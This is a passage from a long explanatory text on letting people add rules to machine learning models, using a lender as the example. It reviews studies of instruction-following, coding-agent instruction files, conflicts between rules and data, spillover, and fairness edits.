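Vasileva tested 14 models on text with up to 12 rules and concluded that the models become unreliable beyond five or six. The decline levelled off at about 16 per cent, so the multiplication is only an approximation. As the number of rules grew, rules about how parts of the text relate failed faster than rules about words.

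These tests are harder in one respect than most uses of feedback rules, because every rule applies to every answer. A lender might have 80 rules, with only two or three applying to any one applicant. The model still has to identify those rules, and *SafePyramid* suggests that this becomes difficult when rules have exceptions.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 indicate that models still have trouble following many instructions. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads instructions over a conversation, and models followed only 37.5 per cent of individual constraints on average. They did considerably better on instructions about meaning than on those about format, which is encouraging for someone writing a moderation or lending rule. *LIFT* (2026) attaches constraints to particular sections of a document. When the number per section was held constant, constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on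 the strongest models but still made smaller ones perform worse. Users with small models therefore have more to gain from splitting up a long list of rules.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that repeating the rules at the end of the input was often an effective remedy. The review also gives a reason to be careful about using another language model to check compliance. In one experiment with ten instructions, a judging model passed 65.7 per cent of answers as fully compliant, but a program that checked each instruction exactly passed only 21.3 per cent. No program can check a rule about threats or hospital stays, so users of such rules need people to read a sample of the decisions.

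### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers already write plain-language rules for coding agents, which are language models that edit software and run commands. More than 60,000 public projects include a file of instructions for these agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file might describe how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents complete real tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a file, and ran four agents on each task with the developers' file, with a file written by a language model, and with no file. They also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no developer-written file.

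| Instruction file | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | +2.4% | Up to +19% |
| Written by a model, same projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |

None of the changes in success relative to having no file was statistically significant. Agents did significantly better with developers' files than with model-written ones. The agents were from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may benefit more from the files.

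The files brought no improvement even though agents followed their instructions. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

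An agent can therefore follow its instructions closely without doing the main task any better. The file may still serve its purpose, because the study judged success by whether the finished code passed its tests, while a developer who writes "use uv" may simply want everyone on the project to use the same tool. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements that agents couldn't learn from the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. An officer's instructions to a language model could likewise state the new age limit and how to treat hospital stays, but leave out general advice about judging applications carefully.

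## When a rule contradicts the data or another rule

The lender rejected 120 of the 200 past applicants whom the officer's rule would approve. It needs to know why the rule conflicts with the records before choosing between a hard rule and a soft one.

### Why a rule and the data disagree

A rule may contradict the data because the data is out of date, for example when a lender has adopted a new age limit since collecting it. The data may also be distorted, as in the pneumonia records where asthma looked protective, or the rule may be wrong.

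A rule that sets a new policy is correct by definition, but a rule based on a factual belief needs evidence. Suppose the loan officer believes that people aged 27 to 30 now repay as reliably as older borrowers, and wants to approve them. Past decisions can't show whether this is true, since the people the lender rejected never had a loan to repay.

Accuracy on old held-out data can't show whether the policy has changed, the records are distorted or the officer is mistaken either. Suppose the lender holds out 10,000 applications with the same proportions as before, and the original model reproduces all 200 past decisions in the covered group. An edited model that approves all 200 makes 120 new errors, so its measured accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points. The fall is the same size in all three cases. Nair (2023) points out in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*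 that when people write rules to cover conditions missing from the training data, the test data may lack those conditions too.

Other kinds of evidence do separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Old held-out data | Recent cases | How the data were collected | Small trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | Contradict the rule | Support the rule | No fault | Supports the rule |
| The data are distorted | Contradict the rule | Contradict it if the distortion continues | A fault | Supports the rule |
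| The rule is wrong | Contradict the rule | Contradict the rule | No fault | Contradicts the rule |

Recent cases are the easiest to check, because the lender only has to sort the applicants the rule covers by date. But they won't reveal a distortion that is still going on. If a hospital keeps sending asthma patients to intensive care, next year's records will be just as misleading. To find such a distortion, somebody has to ask who is missing from the table, who assigned the labels, and what happened to people between the measurements and the outcome.

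For a trial, the lender could approve 50 randomly chosen applicants whom the rule covers and the model would reject. If 45 of them repay, the true repayment rate is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. That is enough to rule out 60 per cent, but not to distinguish 90 per cent from 85. The lender also has to wait until the loans have had time to go bad. Some trials would be unethical, such as sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma to see how many die.

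A rule can also be right about only some of the cases it covers, so it's worth reading the 120 contradictory cases before running a trial. If most of those applicants had missed payments, the rule probably needs another condition.

### Counting a rule as cases

When neither the rule nor the data clearly deserves to win, the lender can treat the rule as if it were a number of extra cases. Suppose the officer believes that 90 per cent of covered applicants should be approved, and the lender decides that this opinion is worth 50 cases. The rule then contributes 45 approvals out of 50. Adding the 200 observed cases, with their 80 approvals, gives 125 approvals out of 250, or 50 per cent. In general, for a rule worth *n* cases,

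estimated approval rate = (0.9*n* + 80) / (*n* + 200).

| The rule is worth | Approvals | Total cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 4.5 + 80 = 84.5 | 205 | 41% |
| 50 cases | 45 + 80 = 125 | 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 cases | 900 + 80 = 980 | 1,200 | 82% |

The answer depends heavily on *n*, but people don't usually think of their opinions as numbers of cases, so it may be easier to ask how far off the officer's 90 per cent could be. In the standard statistical version of this calculation, a weight of 50 means the officer is about 95 per cent sure that the true rate is between roughly 80 and 97 per cent. A weight of 1,000 narrows this range to between 88 and 92 per cent, and few officers could honestly claim to know a rate that precisely.

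The calculation also assumes that the 200 old cases are good evidence about future ones. If the policy has changed, they reflect the old policy rather than the current one. The lender could then count each old case as a tenth of a case, which leaves 8 approvals out of 20 and raises the estimate for a 50-case rule to 53 out of 70, or 76 per cent. So the lender should work out why the rule and the data disagree before deciding how much weight to give each.

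*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of counting in EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders by the words they contain. Its classifier counts how often each word has appeared in each folder. Like most classifiers of its type, it adds a small number of virtual occurrences to each count, usually one, so that an unseen word doesn't get a probability of zero. The user can change that number by dragging a bar. If a word has appeared twice in messages about hockey and the user raises its virtual count from 1 to 10, the classifier treats the word as having appeared 12 times instead of 3.

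As the user labels more messages, the real counts grow and would gradually outweigh the user's opinion. Kulesza and colleagues prevent this by keeping the ratio constant, so once the word has appeared 20 times, the virtual count rises to 100. This suits a policy, which shouldn't weaken as data accumulate, but it's a poor choice for a belief that might be false, because no amount of evidence would correct it. With a fixed weight of 50, by contrast, 2,000 reliable cases with 800 approvals would lower the officer's estimate to 41 per cent.

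Nair measures a rule's weight in errors instead of cases. The method extends column generation, the technique for finding short rule sets, by adding a penalty for each user rule that the final set leaves out. The penalty is a fraction *c* of the number of training cases, and is roughly the number of extra errors a rule can cause before the software drops it. In one experiment Nair set *c* to 0.05. With 10,000 applications, that would allow 500 errors, so the 120 contradictory labels would not be enough to remove the officer's rule. They could remove it only if *c* were below 0.012.

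That experiment used tic-tac-toe, where the correct rules are known. With only 5 per cent of the training data and no user rules, the median accuracy was 59 per cent. Given all eight winning lines as rules, the software produced a perfect model. A second experiment predicted survival for 1,783 intensive care admissions with suspected sepsis, using an expert's rules about drug combinations, which followed earlier research. The rules made little difference to accuracy but brought the model closer to the expert's reasoning. The expert could still be wrong about the drugs, and Nair warns that nobody has validated the rules clinically.

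### FROTE with a wrong expert

Alkan and colleagues let users express doubt through probabilistic rules, and ran a small experiment on whether this helps when the expert is wrong. As in their other tests, a program generated the rules. Each run used one rule, and the training data contained none of the cases it covered. The rule did not change the correct labels for the test cases.

FROTE gave each synthetic case the rule's label with probability *p*. Otherwise it used the label of the real case that the synthetic one was based on, or a random different class if that label matched the rule's. The table gives the change in agreement with the true labels among covered cases, with the standard deviation over 50 runs of logistic regression.

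| Confidence in the rule, *p* | Mushroom | Wine | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.206 ± 0.344 | +0.416 ± 0.305 | +0.005 ± 0.015 |
| 0.6 | +0.242 ± 0.386 | +0.448 ± 0.317 | +0.005 ± 0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.249 ± 0.390 | +0.423 ± 0.348 | +0.007 ± 0.015 |
| 1.0 | +0.173 ± 0.296 | +0.338 ± 0.327 | +0.005 ± 0.015 |

Lowering a rule's confidence improved results somewhat on the mushroom and wine data and made almost no difference on the breast cancer data. But the standard deviations are several times larger than these differences. If we treat the runs as independent, even the biggest gap, between 0.448 and 0.338 on the wine data, is less than two standard errors. The advantage also disappears in the overall score, which includes cases the rule doesn't cover. On the wine data, that score fell at every confidence level, and least at full confidence.

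Surprisingly, agreement with the true labels rose even when FROTE followed a wrong rule completely. The original models had never seen a case the rule covered, so they may have done so badly on those cases that almost any rule helped. The rules were also random alterations of sensible ones and may have been right about many of the cases they covered. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about an expert who is confidently wrong about cases the model already handles well. An officer who isn't sure can still reasonably write 80 per cent instead of 100, but this test is weak support for doing so.

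### An experiment with a conflict built in

Chen and colleagues had 43 university students from 18 academic subjects edit models that conflicted with what the students had been told. Each student was given three tasks, which were to predict income, house prices and heart disease. To create the conflict, the researchers split each data set in two, by gender for income and heart disease, and by whether a house was more or less than 50 years old for house prices. They trained the model on one part and derived a guideline rule from the other, called the target data. Every participant received this rule as background knowledge.

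Fifteen participants could only read the model's rules. Another 14 wrote and edited rules by hand, with the rules' accuracy on display. The last 14 used CoExplain, which can also propose changes by training on data. The results are averages over the three tasks:

| | Read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the target data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
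| Edit operations | None | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time | None | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

Editing by hand lowered performance by 19.1 percentage points on the original data and raised it by 21.9 on the target data. On these averages, hand editing improves overall performance only if at least 47 per cent of future cases resemble the target data. With AI help, the loss was 9.0 points and the gain 26.2, so the threshold drops to about 26 per cent. A lender that has completely changed its policy would be well above either threshold, but an officer who has noticed a few unusual applicants might not be.

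The gain on the target data is less certain than the loss on the original data, which was statistically clear. On the target data, the average differences from the read-only group were large, but the type of interface had no significant overall effect, and the effect varied strongly between tasks.

Participants also had to predict the model's answers, first without seeing its rules and then with the rules on screen. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly in each condition:

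| Task | Read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6, then 77.1 | 80.6, then 87.5 | 81.4, then 91.9 |
| House prices | 61.6, then 61.9 | 82.5, then 89.6 | 80.6, then 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5, then 74.4 | 89.2, then 92.8 | 84.4, then 93.9 |

People who edited the rules predicted the model much better than the read-only group, and the two editing groups didn't differ significantly. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." The comparison is a little unfair to the read-only group, who received a guideline that contradicted their model and couldn't reconcile the two. Some of their errors may have come from following the guideline.

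The experiment also didn't test whether people know something useful that a model lacks, because the researchers supplied the knowledge. The guideline rule came from a network trained on the target data, and the hand-edited rules ended up only about three edits away from the guideline. The results do show that people without training in the field can put knowledge they have into a model within a few minutes. They don't show whether an expert's own knowledge is as good as the guideline.

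When CoExplain's suggestions differed from users' rules, the users usually gave way, accepting about 90 per cent of its edits. Some had good reasons; one pharmacy student, for example, didn't know the usual range for maximum heart rate. Others deferred without such a reason. One wanted to predict house prices from the age of the house but, after the software kept removing that feature, decided to "just follow the AI and see". If the software is trained on distorted data, such deference would undo the corrections that users are there to make.

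Chen and colleagues also estimated how many labelled cases would improve the model as much as the edits did. In the heart disease task, they trained the original model further on target cases labelled by the guideline rule. The model needed 148 of these cases to match the average accuracy that participants reached with CoExplain. Labelling them would take a person about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing. This is one of the few direct measurements of how many labelled cases a user's rules can replace, but it comes from a single task with four features, and a program supplied the labels.

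### Earlier studies that point in different directions

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) found that users' edits made a model worse. The study's website, YourNews, recommended articles by comparing them with a profile of keywords from articles the user had already read. One version displayed the profile and let users add or remove keywords, which changed the recommendations immediately. The other kept the profile hidden. Ten graduate students acted as information analysts and collected articles for reports on school security and food contamination, using a different version for each topic.

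| | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collected articles that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |

People who edited more tended to get worse recommendations, and removing keywords appeared to do more damage than adding them. After one student removed 15 keywords and added one, only 30 per cent of the top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94 and 100 per cent for two students on the same topic who made no changes. There were only five people per topic, so the pattern depends heavily on that one student. It is also unclear whether editing made the recommendations worse, because people who get bad recommendations have more reason to edit.

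Ahn and colleagues offer another possible reason. The site kept recommending stories that users had already read, and some users may have removed keywords to stop seeing them. The annotators who judged relevance would have counted those stories as good recommendations, so an edit that did what the user wanted could lower the score. But a 2004 study by Waern had also found that editing typically harmed good profiles, though it improved poor ones, and Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky concluded in *NewsMe* that people should use profile editing with caution.

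Kulesza and colleagues got a much better result with EluciDebug. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to train a classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 were available to label. Of the participants, 37 could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see which words the classifier used, add or remove words, and change their importance.

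The group that could edit words finished with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the group that could only label. Each action by the editing group improved the score about twice as much as one by the labelling group. However, these classifiers used a short list of words, which the software chose for the labelling group but the editing group could extend. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. It had labelled an average of 182 messages, compared with 47 for the editing group. Editing words improved a classifier faster when there was little data, but labelling produced a better classifier given enough labels and a larger vocabulary.

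The studies differ mainly in how much room the model left for improvement and in what the users knew:

| Study | Model before editing | What users knew | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Already recommended mostly relevant articles | Little about the topics beyond what they read | Worse |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Trained on ten messages | Common words from two familiar sports | Better than labels alone on a short word list |
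| Chen and colleagues | Wrong for the target data by design | A guideline learned from the target data | Better on the target data, worse on the original |

Editing helped when the user had information that the model lacked. YourNews built its profiles from what users had read, so they could delete a lot from a profile but had little to add. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to let users correct their mistakes. They suspect it failed because users couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Participants rated the editable version at least as highly as the non-editable one, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an edit worked.

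### When two rules conflict

A second officer may disagree with the first. Alkan and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if at least one case could satisfy both clauses and the rules give different labels or different probabilities. Software can check whether such a case is possible by combining the two clauses and looking for a feature whose conditions can't all hold. For example, "age > 26" and "age < 25" can't both be true, so a rule that requires one can't conflict with a rule that requires the other. A person can meet both "age > 26" and "years in current job < 2", so rules with those two clauses could conflict.

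Checking the clauses of two rules for conflicts is safer than searching past records for people covered by both rules, because the first such person may not have applied yet. But it also flags combinations that never occur in practice, so the records help show which conflicts matter. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for 20 rules to 19,900 for 200. A computer can easily check that many, but resolving the conflicts is slow.

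The definition can flag harmless differences and miss real disagreements. Two rules that give approval probabilities of 80 and 90 per cent formally conflict, even though both would normally lead to approval. "Approve applicants over 26" and "approve applicants over 30" don't conflict because they have the same label, even if whoever wrote the second rule meant that nobody younger should get a loan. The software can't detect that disagreement unless that person also writes a rule rejecting younger applicants.

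Suppose the first officer's rule approves applicants over 26 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree, and the second officer's rule rejects anyone with less than two years in their current job. The first covers 200 past applicants and the second covers 900. Thirty people satisfy both clauses, and the lender has several ways to treat them:

| Method | Treatment of the 30 applicants |
|---|---|
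| Exclude the overlap | Neither rule applies, so the model decides |
| Mix the labels | A new rule gives them a 50% chance of approval |
| Rank the rules | All approved or all rejected, depending on which rule comes first |
| Seek agreement | The officers write a new rule for them |

To exclude the overlap, the software adds "and not the other clause" to each rule. The approval rule gains the condition "years in current job ≥ 2". The rejection rule becomes three rules, because an applicant can fail the approval clause in three ways. These reject people with less than two years in their job who are 26 or younger, earn 50,000 or less, or have no master's degree, respectively. The three rules overlap but don't conflict, because they all reject the applicant. If the lender's rules have many conditions, repeated exclusions can make a short list of rules very hard to read.

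Exclusion often favors one side. If the lender rejected 25 of the 30 applicants in the past, a model trained on those decisions will probably keep rejecting people like them, which is most of what the second officer wanted.

Mixing works only for soft rules, since a loan must be either approved or rejected. FROTE would label about half the synthetic cases in the overlap "approve" and the rest "reject", so the model's predictions there would depend on other features. An even split also treats both officers as equally reliable. The lender can instead count each rule as a number of cases, as before. If the first rule gives 90 per cent and counts as 50 cases, and the second gives 10 per cent and counts as 100, the combined estimate is (45 + 10) / 150, or about 37 per cent. The lender can include the 30 past decisions in the same calculation if they are still relevant.

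Ranking rules by priority works for legal requirements, as it does in an overlay. But when two officers of equal standing write conflicting rules, ranking decides which rule applies without anyone finding out which officer is right.

For rules based on experience, asking the officers to agree is the slowest method but the only one that can produce new information. They might look through the 30 files and notice that 18 applicants had just moved to a better-paid job, while the other 12 had changed jobs repeatedly. A rule that separates these groups would satisfy both officers, though neither had written it. Alkan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to get people to agree on a set of rules than to get everyone who labels data to apply the same standard. That seems plausible for a few dozen rules, but their experiments assume that every conflict is already resolved, and none involved people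 trying to agree.

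## Effects of an edit on cases the user did not have in mind

Spillover is any change that an edit causes in predictions its author did not intend to change. It can occur even when the rule fits the data and conflicts with no other rule. Spillover has several causes, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

### How spillover happens

The simplest cause of these unintended effects is a clause that covers more people than its author pictured. The second officer's rule, for example, rejects anyone with less than two years in their current job. The officer may have been thinking of people who change jobs repeatedly, but the clause also covers new graduates and parents returning to work. The lender can find these people in advance by listing everyone the clause covers. If an overlay flips labels, the list will be incomplete, because the overlay also changes decisions for people who satisfy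 only the old clause.

Retraining can change predictions well outside the clause, which is why Alkan and colleagues score those cases separately. To find this damage, the lender has to compare old and new predictions for all applicants.

Retraining can also replace one fault with another. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) compares retraining discriminatory models to remove bias with adding program-derived rules that withhold a model's answer in sensitive cases. Retraining reduced the number of discriminatory cases that a search could find, but often made the worst discrimination more severe. Adding rules to the original model reduced the worst discrimination the most in 67 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers suspect that retraining introduces new weaknesses.

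Correlated features are a further cause, as when years since leaving school took over the effect of age in the retrained additive model.

Edits can also interact. Suppose a model gives every applicant 5.0 points, subtracts 0.8 for a short job history and 0.8 for large debts, and approves scores of 5 or more. People with one of these weaknesses usually repay, but people with both usually don't. One officer adds a point for applicants with short job histories, and another adds a point for those with large debts:

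| Applicants | Number | Right decision | No edits | First edit | Second edit | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short job history only | 60 | Approve | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Large debts only | 60 | Approve | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Both weaknesses | 150 | Reject | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| **Wrong decisions** | | | 120 | 60 | 60 | 150 |

If both officers test their edits on the original model, each sees the errors fall by half, but with both edits the model approves 150 people who should not get a loan. Testing the second edit on a model that already contains the first would reveal the problem. Edits can also do harm alone but help together, as most of the marriage patches of Murty and colleagues did.

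### Rules written for one patient

Lee and Teo, in *RuleEdit*, measured what happens when people's corrections to a model for one case spread to others. They recruited 21 people. Nine were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation, and the other 12 were health workers with little such experience or students in health subjects.

The participants worked with videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. Two neural networks scored each movement from 0 to 2, one for range of motion (how fully the patient completed the movement) and the other for compensation, such as leaning forward or lifting the shoulder to make up for a weak arm. The data came from 15 patients and 10 healthy people.

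The software combined its networks with simple rules learned from the same data. Each rule used two thresholds to convert one measurement, such as how far the shoulder moved, into one of the three scores. The software then averaged the probabilities from the three best rules with the network's.

In the first phase, the rules served only as a warning. Participants judged a video, saw the network's answer and then made a final decision. In one condition, the screen also showed where the rules disagreed with the network. With this warning, 82.0 per cent of final decisions were correct, compared with 69.7 per cent without it. Participants accepted 37.9 per cent of the network's wrong answers with the warning and 58.4 per cent without it. Disagreement between the rules and the network predicted the network's errors better than the network's own confidence did, so it could help users decide which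 cases need a correction.

In the second phase, participants selected rules and adjusted their thresholds. They made six edits across three cases with each of two previews, which they could look at before deciding whether to keep an edit. The basic preview projected how the edit would change performance. The richer preview also mapped the cases, placing similar ones close together, and showed how the cases and the centre of each class would move.

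| Average change from the original model, in percentage points | Basic preview | Richer preview |
|---|---|---|
| Edited patient | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Pooled across patients | +2.38 | −5.05 |
| Pooled, therapists only | +5.58 | −2.95 |
| Pooled, other participants | 0.00 | −6.46 |

For the local result, Lee and Teo applied each edited rule only to the patient it was written for and measured the change on held-out data. They describe two ways to compute a global result. One applies a patient's edited rules to other patients, and the other retrains a single network on the labels that participants corrected for all patients. They don't make clear how much each contributes to the pooled figures. In a separate analysis of retraining, they report a loss of 6.46 points, the same as the pooled figure for the less experienced participants. The pooled results may therefore partly reflect retraining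 on corrected labels. If so, the local and global rows differ in the kind of edit as well as in the patients.

Lee and Teo attribute the pooled loss mainly to compensation, which therapists have to assess differently for each patient. Retraining improved the scores for range of motion by about 2 points at best and worsened those for compensation by about 15. If a patient naturally moves 8 centimetres forward when reaching, a therapist might raise the threshold for compensation from 5 to 9 centimetres. That would be right for this patient but would miss another who leans 8 centimetres to spare a weak arm. A preview that helps the therapist fit the rule more closely to the first patient can therefore make it worse for the second. This would explain why the better preview coincided with the worse pooled result, though the study didn't test this. The preview also estimated the effect of only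 one person's proposed edit, so nobody could see the combined effect of all the edits.

The local gain also needs some caution, because participants edited cases where the network was wrong or where they disagreed with it, which left unusual room for improvement. Performance can't exceed 100 per cent, so an average gain of 36 points means that the original model scored at most 64 per cent on the edited patients, compared with an average F1 score above 80 per cent across all patients.

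With only 15 patients, a few unusual ones could also strongly affect the pooled result. The significance tests make the findings look firmer than they are. Lee and Teo report p-values below 0.001 for the therapists alone, but the test they used can't give a value that low with one pair of results from each of nine people. They apparently treated several results from the same person as independent.

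By default, RuleEdit applies each rule only to the patient it was written for, which avoids most unintended effects on other cases. Similarly, a loan officer who writes a rule based on knowledge of the employers in one town could limit it to the local branch until the lender has tested it elsewhere.

### Edits that fit the score on the screen

A preview can mislead people with technical training too. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people who had studied or built machine learning models to improve a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should keep using each one. For each word, the screen showed ten short extracts containing it and the F1 score the model would get with and without it.

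Wu and colleagues trained the model on 400 reviews and calculated the displayed scores from another 100. They kept 2,500 more for a final test that participants never saw.

| F1 score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews behind the displayed score | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall on the test reviews was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that editing did harm, but it does show that the displayed score can rise without any improvement on other reviews. With 100 reviews, a handful of changed predictions can raise the score by four points, and participants consulted the same 100 reviews 56 times. Their own sense of whether a word was emotional influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did.

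The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment didn't measure how the edited models would do on product reviews or news.

People often begin an edit with one glaring mistake. Wu and colleagues simulated this habit with a program that took the most badly misclassified document and changed the words the model used until the model labeled it correctly. The program then kept or discarded the whole set of changes, depending on the meaning of the words, the score on the feedback documents, or both. Two other strategies deleted single words or replaced them with phrases. Across 97,200 runs on film reviews, tweets and emails, none of the three strategies had a significant overall effect.

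Edits helped slightly when the program had 500 labelled documents but hurt slightly when it had 5,000. This agrees with the study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which editing words helped a classifier that started with ten messages. Deleting a word affects every document that contains it, so these results apply more directly to changes in weights and curves than to a rule with a narrow clause.

Wu and colleagues suggest giving users a wider view of the data and the model before inviting changes. *EXMOS* (2024) offers some support for this. In that study, healthcare experts adjusted a model's training data after seeing explanations of the whole data set, the whole model or both. Of those who saw both, 88.8 per cent improved the model's accuracy.

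### Unequal effects on groups

Spillover matters most when it falls on one group of people. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants, half of them women, and adopts the second officer's rule about short job histories. The rule doesn't mention gender, but more women than men have recently returned to work after caring for children:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved before the rule | 2,900 (58%) | 3,200 (64%) |
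| Approved before, but less than two years in job | 600 | 150 |
| Approved after the rule | 2,300 (46%) | 3,050 (61%) |

Disparate impact, a common measure of group fairness, is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. Here it falls from 0.91 to 0.75. A value below 0.8, a widely used threshold from US law, counts as a sign of discrimination. The officer could target the intended group more precisely with a clause such as "three or more jobs in the past two years", but the lender would have to repeat the calculation for the new clause.

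Deleting the protected feature from the data does not solve this problem. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) gives the example of a medical model that leaves out gender, where height, weight or body mass index can stand in for gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a test for such features. The test estimates the probability that a person belongs to a group, given the value of one feature, and flags the feature if that probability passes a threshold for any range of its values. The organisation can set the threshold.

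A lender could run a similar test on a clause. In the example, women are half of the applicants but 80 per cent of those who lose a loan. Testing the features one at a time isn't enough, because two conditions that seem harmless separately can together pick out a group. The lender needs to know applicants' gender to run the test, but the model doesn't need it to make decisions.

### When lay users edit for fairness

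In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues asked 388 members of the public to help make a lending model fairer. The model was a logistic regression trained on a financial company's records, and its disparate impact for foreign applicants was 0.718. Participants saw the model's decisions and could mark them as fair or unfair. They could also change the weight of each feature, and 230 of them suggested new weights.

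When the researchers combined all the suggestions, disparate impact rose to 0.814. Used alone, the suggestions from half of the 230 people would have improved the measure, to an average of 0.91, but those from the other half would have worsened it, to an average of 0.63.

The two halves differed most clearly in the weight they gave to credit risk and type of loan, and did not differ significantly on nationality. A participant could therefore make the model harsher on foreigners while thinking only about financial risk. Nakao and colleagues did not show participants how their changes affected the model, so participants had no way to notice this.

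A better disparate impact ratio also doesn't guarantee that anyone in the disadvantaged group gains, because a lender can raise the ratio just by rejecting more citizens. Of the decisions participants marked as unfair, 57.6 per cent were approvals of citizens and only 14.4 per cent were rejections of foreigners.

Pooling helped in Nakao's study but did harm in RuleEdit, probably because Nakao's participants were all editing the same model for the same applicants, so many of their mistakes cancelled out. Lee and Teo's participants were adjusting for different patients, so averaging their adjustments could give a result that was wrong for every patient, even if each adjustment was right for the patient it was made for.

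Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tested whether showing people the effects of edits would help. In their first study, 58 people judged loan decisions without seeing any effects. Reversing the decisions they called unfair and retraining the model on everyone's feedback slightly narrowed the gaps in approval rates by gender, marital status and age.

In the second study, the software retrained a personal copy of the model after each correction by one of 66 new participants. It displayed the updated accuracy and fairness measures, and participants could undo their latest change. The researchers later pooled all the corrections in one model. The table compares approval rates by dividing the lowest rate among the groups by the highest, so 1 would mean equal rates:

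| | Original model | Pooled, labels only | Pooled, labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The gap between age groups widened considerably, even though participants could see a measure of it on the screen. That measure described each participant's own copy of the model, and they could not see the pooled model. On average, participants made property ownership more important, which may have contributed to the wider gap. Older people are more likely to own a home, so an edit meant to reward financial security could favour them.

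The measures also changed in different directions. In the personal models with changed weights, the ratio of approval rates for age worsened by 5.6 per cent on average, while the average odds difference, which compares groups on how often the model approves people who later repay and people who don't, improved by 6.8 per cent. When asked what fairness meant to them, 31 of the 66 participants chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, which neither measure on the screen tests. Taka and colleagues tested this with a third measure, changing an applicant's gender, marital status or age and checking whether the decision changed, and found that the measure hardly differed in the pooled models.

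Participants had only 20 minutes, and many judged the same applications because everyone saw the list in the same order. Both studies also used labels and weights, so neither shows what lay users would do with if-then rules.

### Who writes the rules and whom they affect

Some people will write rules that benefit themselves. A loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans made gains from every "approve" rule, while the lender bears the losses. An officer who wants to help a relative could write a clause that covers five applicants out of 10,000. Even if all five decisions are wrong, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little for a test of the whole model to detect.

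This kind of bias can be unintentional. Nakao and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to rate algorithms as fairer when the algorithms favoured them, even if those algorithms were biased against certain groups.

The danger of a bad rule depends on who it affects. Someone who edits a filter for their own comments mostly harms themselves, and can change the filter back. Loan applicants have no say in a loan officer's rules and may never learn which rule rejected them. It makes sense to let people edit freely when they bear the consequences, and to require approval from someone with nothing to gain when the edits affect other people. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) similarly warns that giving experts direct control over the training data of medical models could introduce bias, cause overfitting or make manipulation easier, and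 recommends oversight by specialists in both AI and the medical field.

Rules have an advantage over most other corrections because a second person can read them. Suppose an officer wants to favour graduates of one university. A reviewer can object within seconds to the rule "IF university = Northfield THEN approve", but if the officer instead relabels 120 old rejections, the reviewer has to work out what those records have in common. Lee and Teo also value rules because they create an explicit link between a person's reasoning and the model's behaviour, which others can audit.

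But a reviewer who reads a rule is more likely to notice obvious favouritism than side effects. The rule about job history looks neutral, and a reviewer can't tell from its wording that four out of five people who lose a loan are women. A dishonest author can also replace the university's name with a less conspicuous feature that most of its graduates share. In these cases, a reviewer needs both the text of the rule and a list of the people whose decisions would change, broken down by group.

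## Testing, recording and undoing edits

Experiments on trust suggest that an officer's opinion of whether their own edit improved a model depends on more than the model's accuracy.

### Why an editor's impression is a weak test

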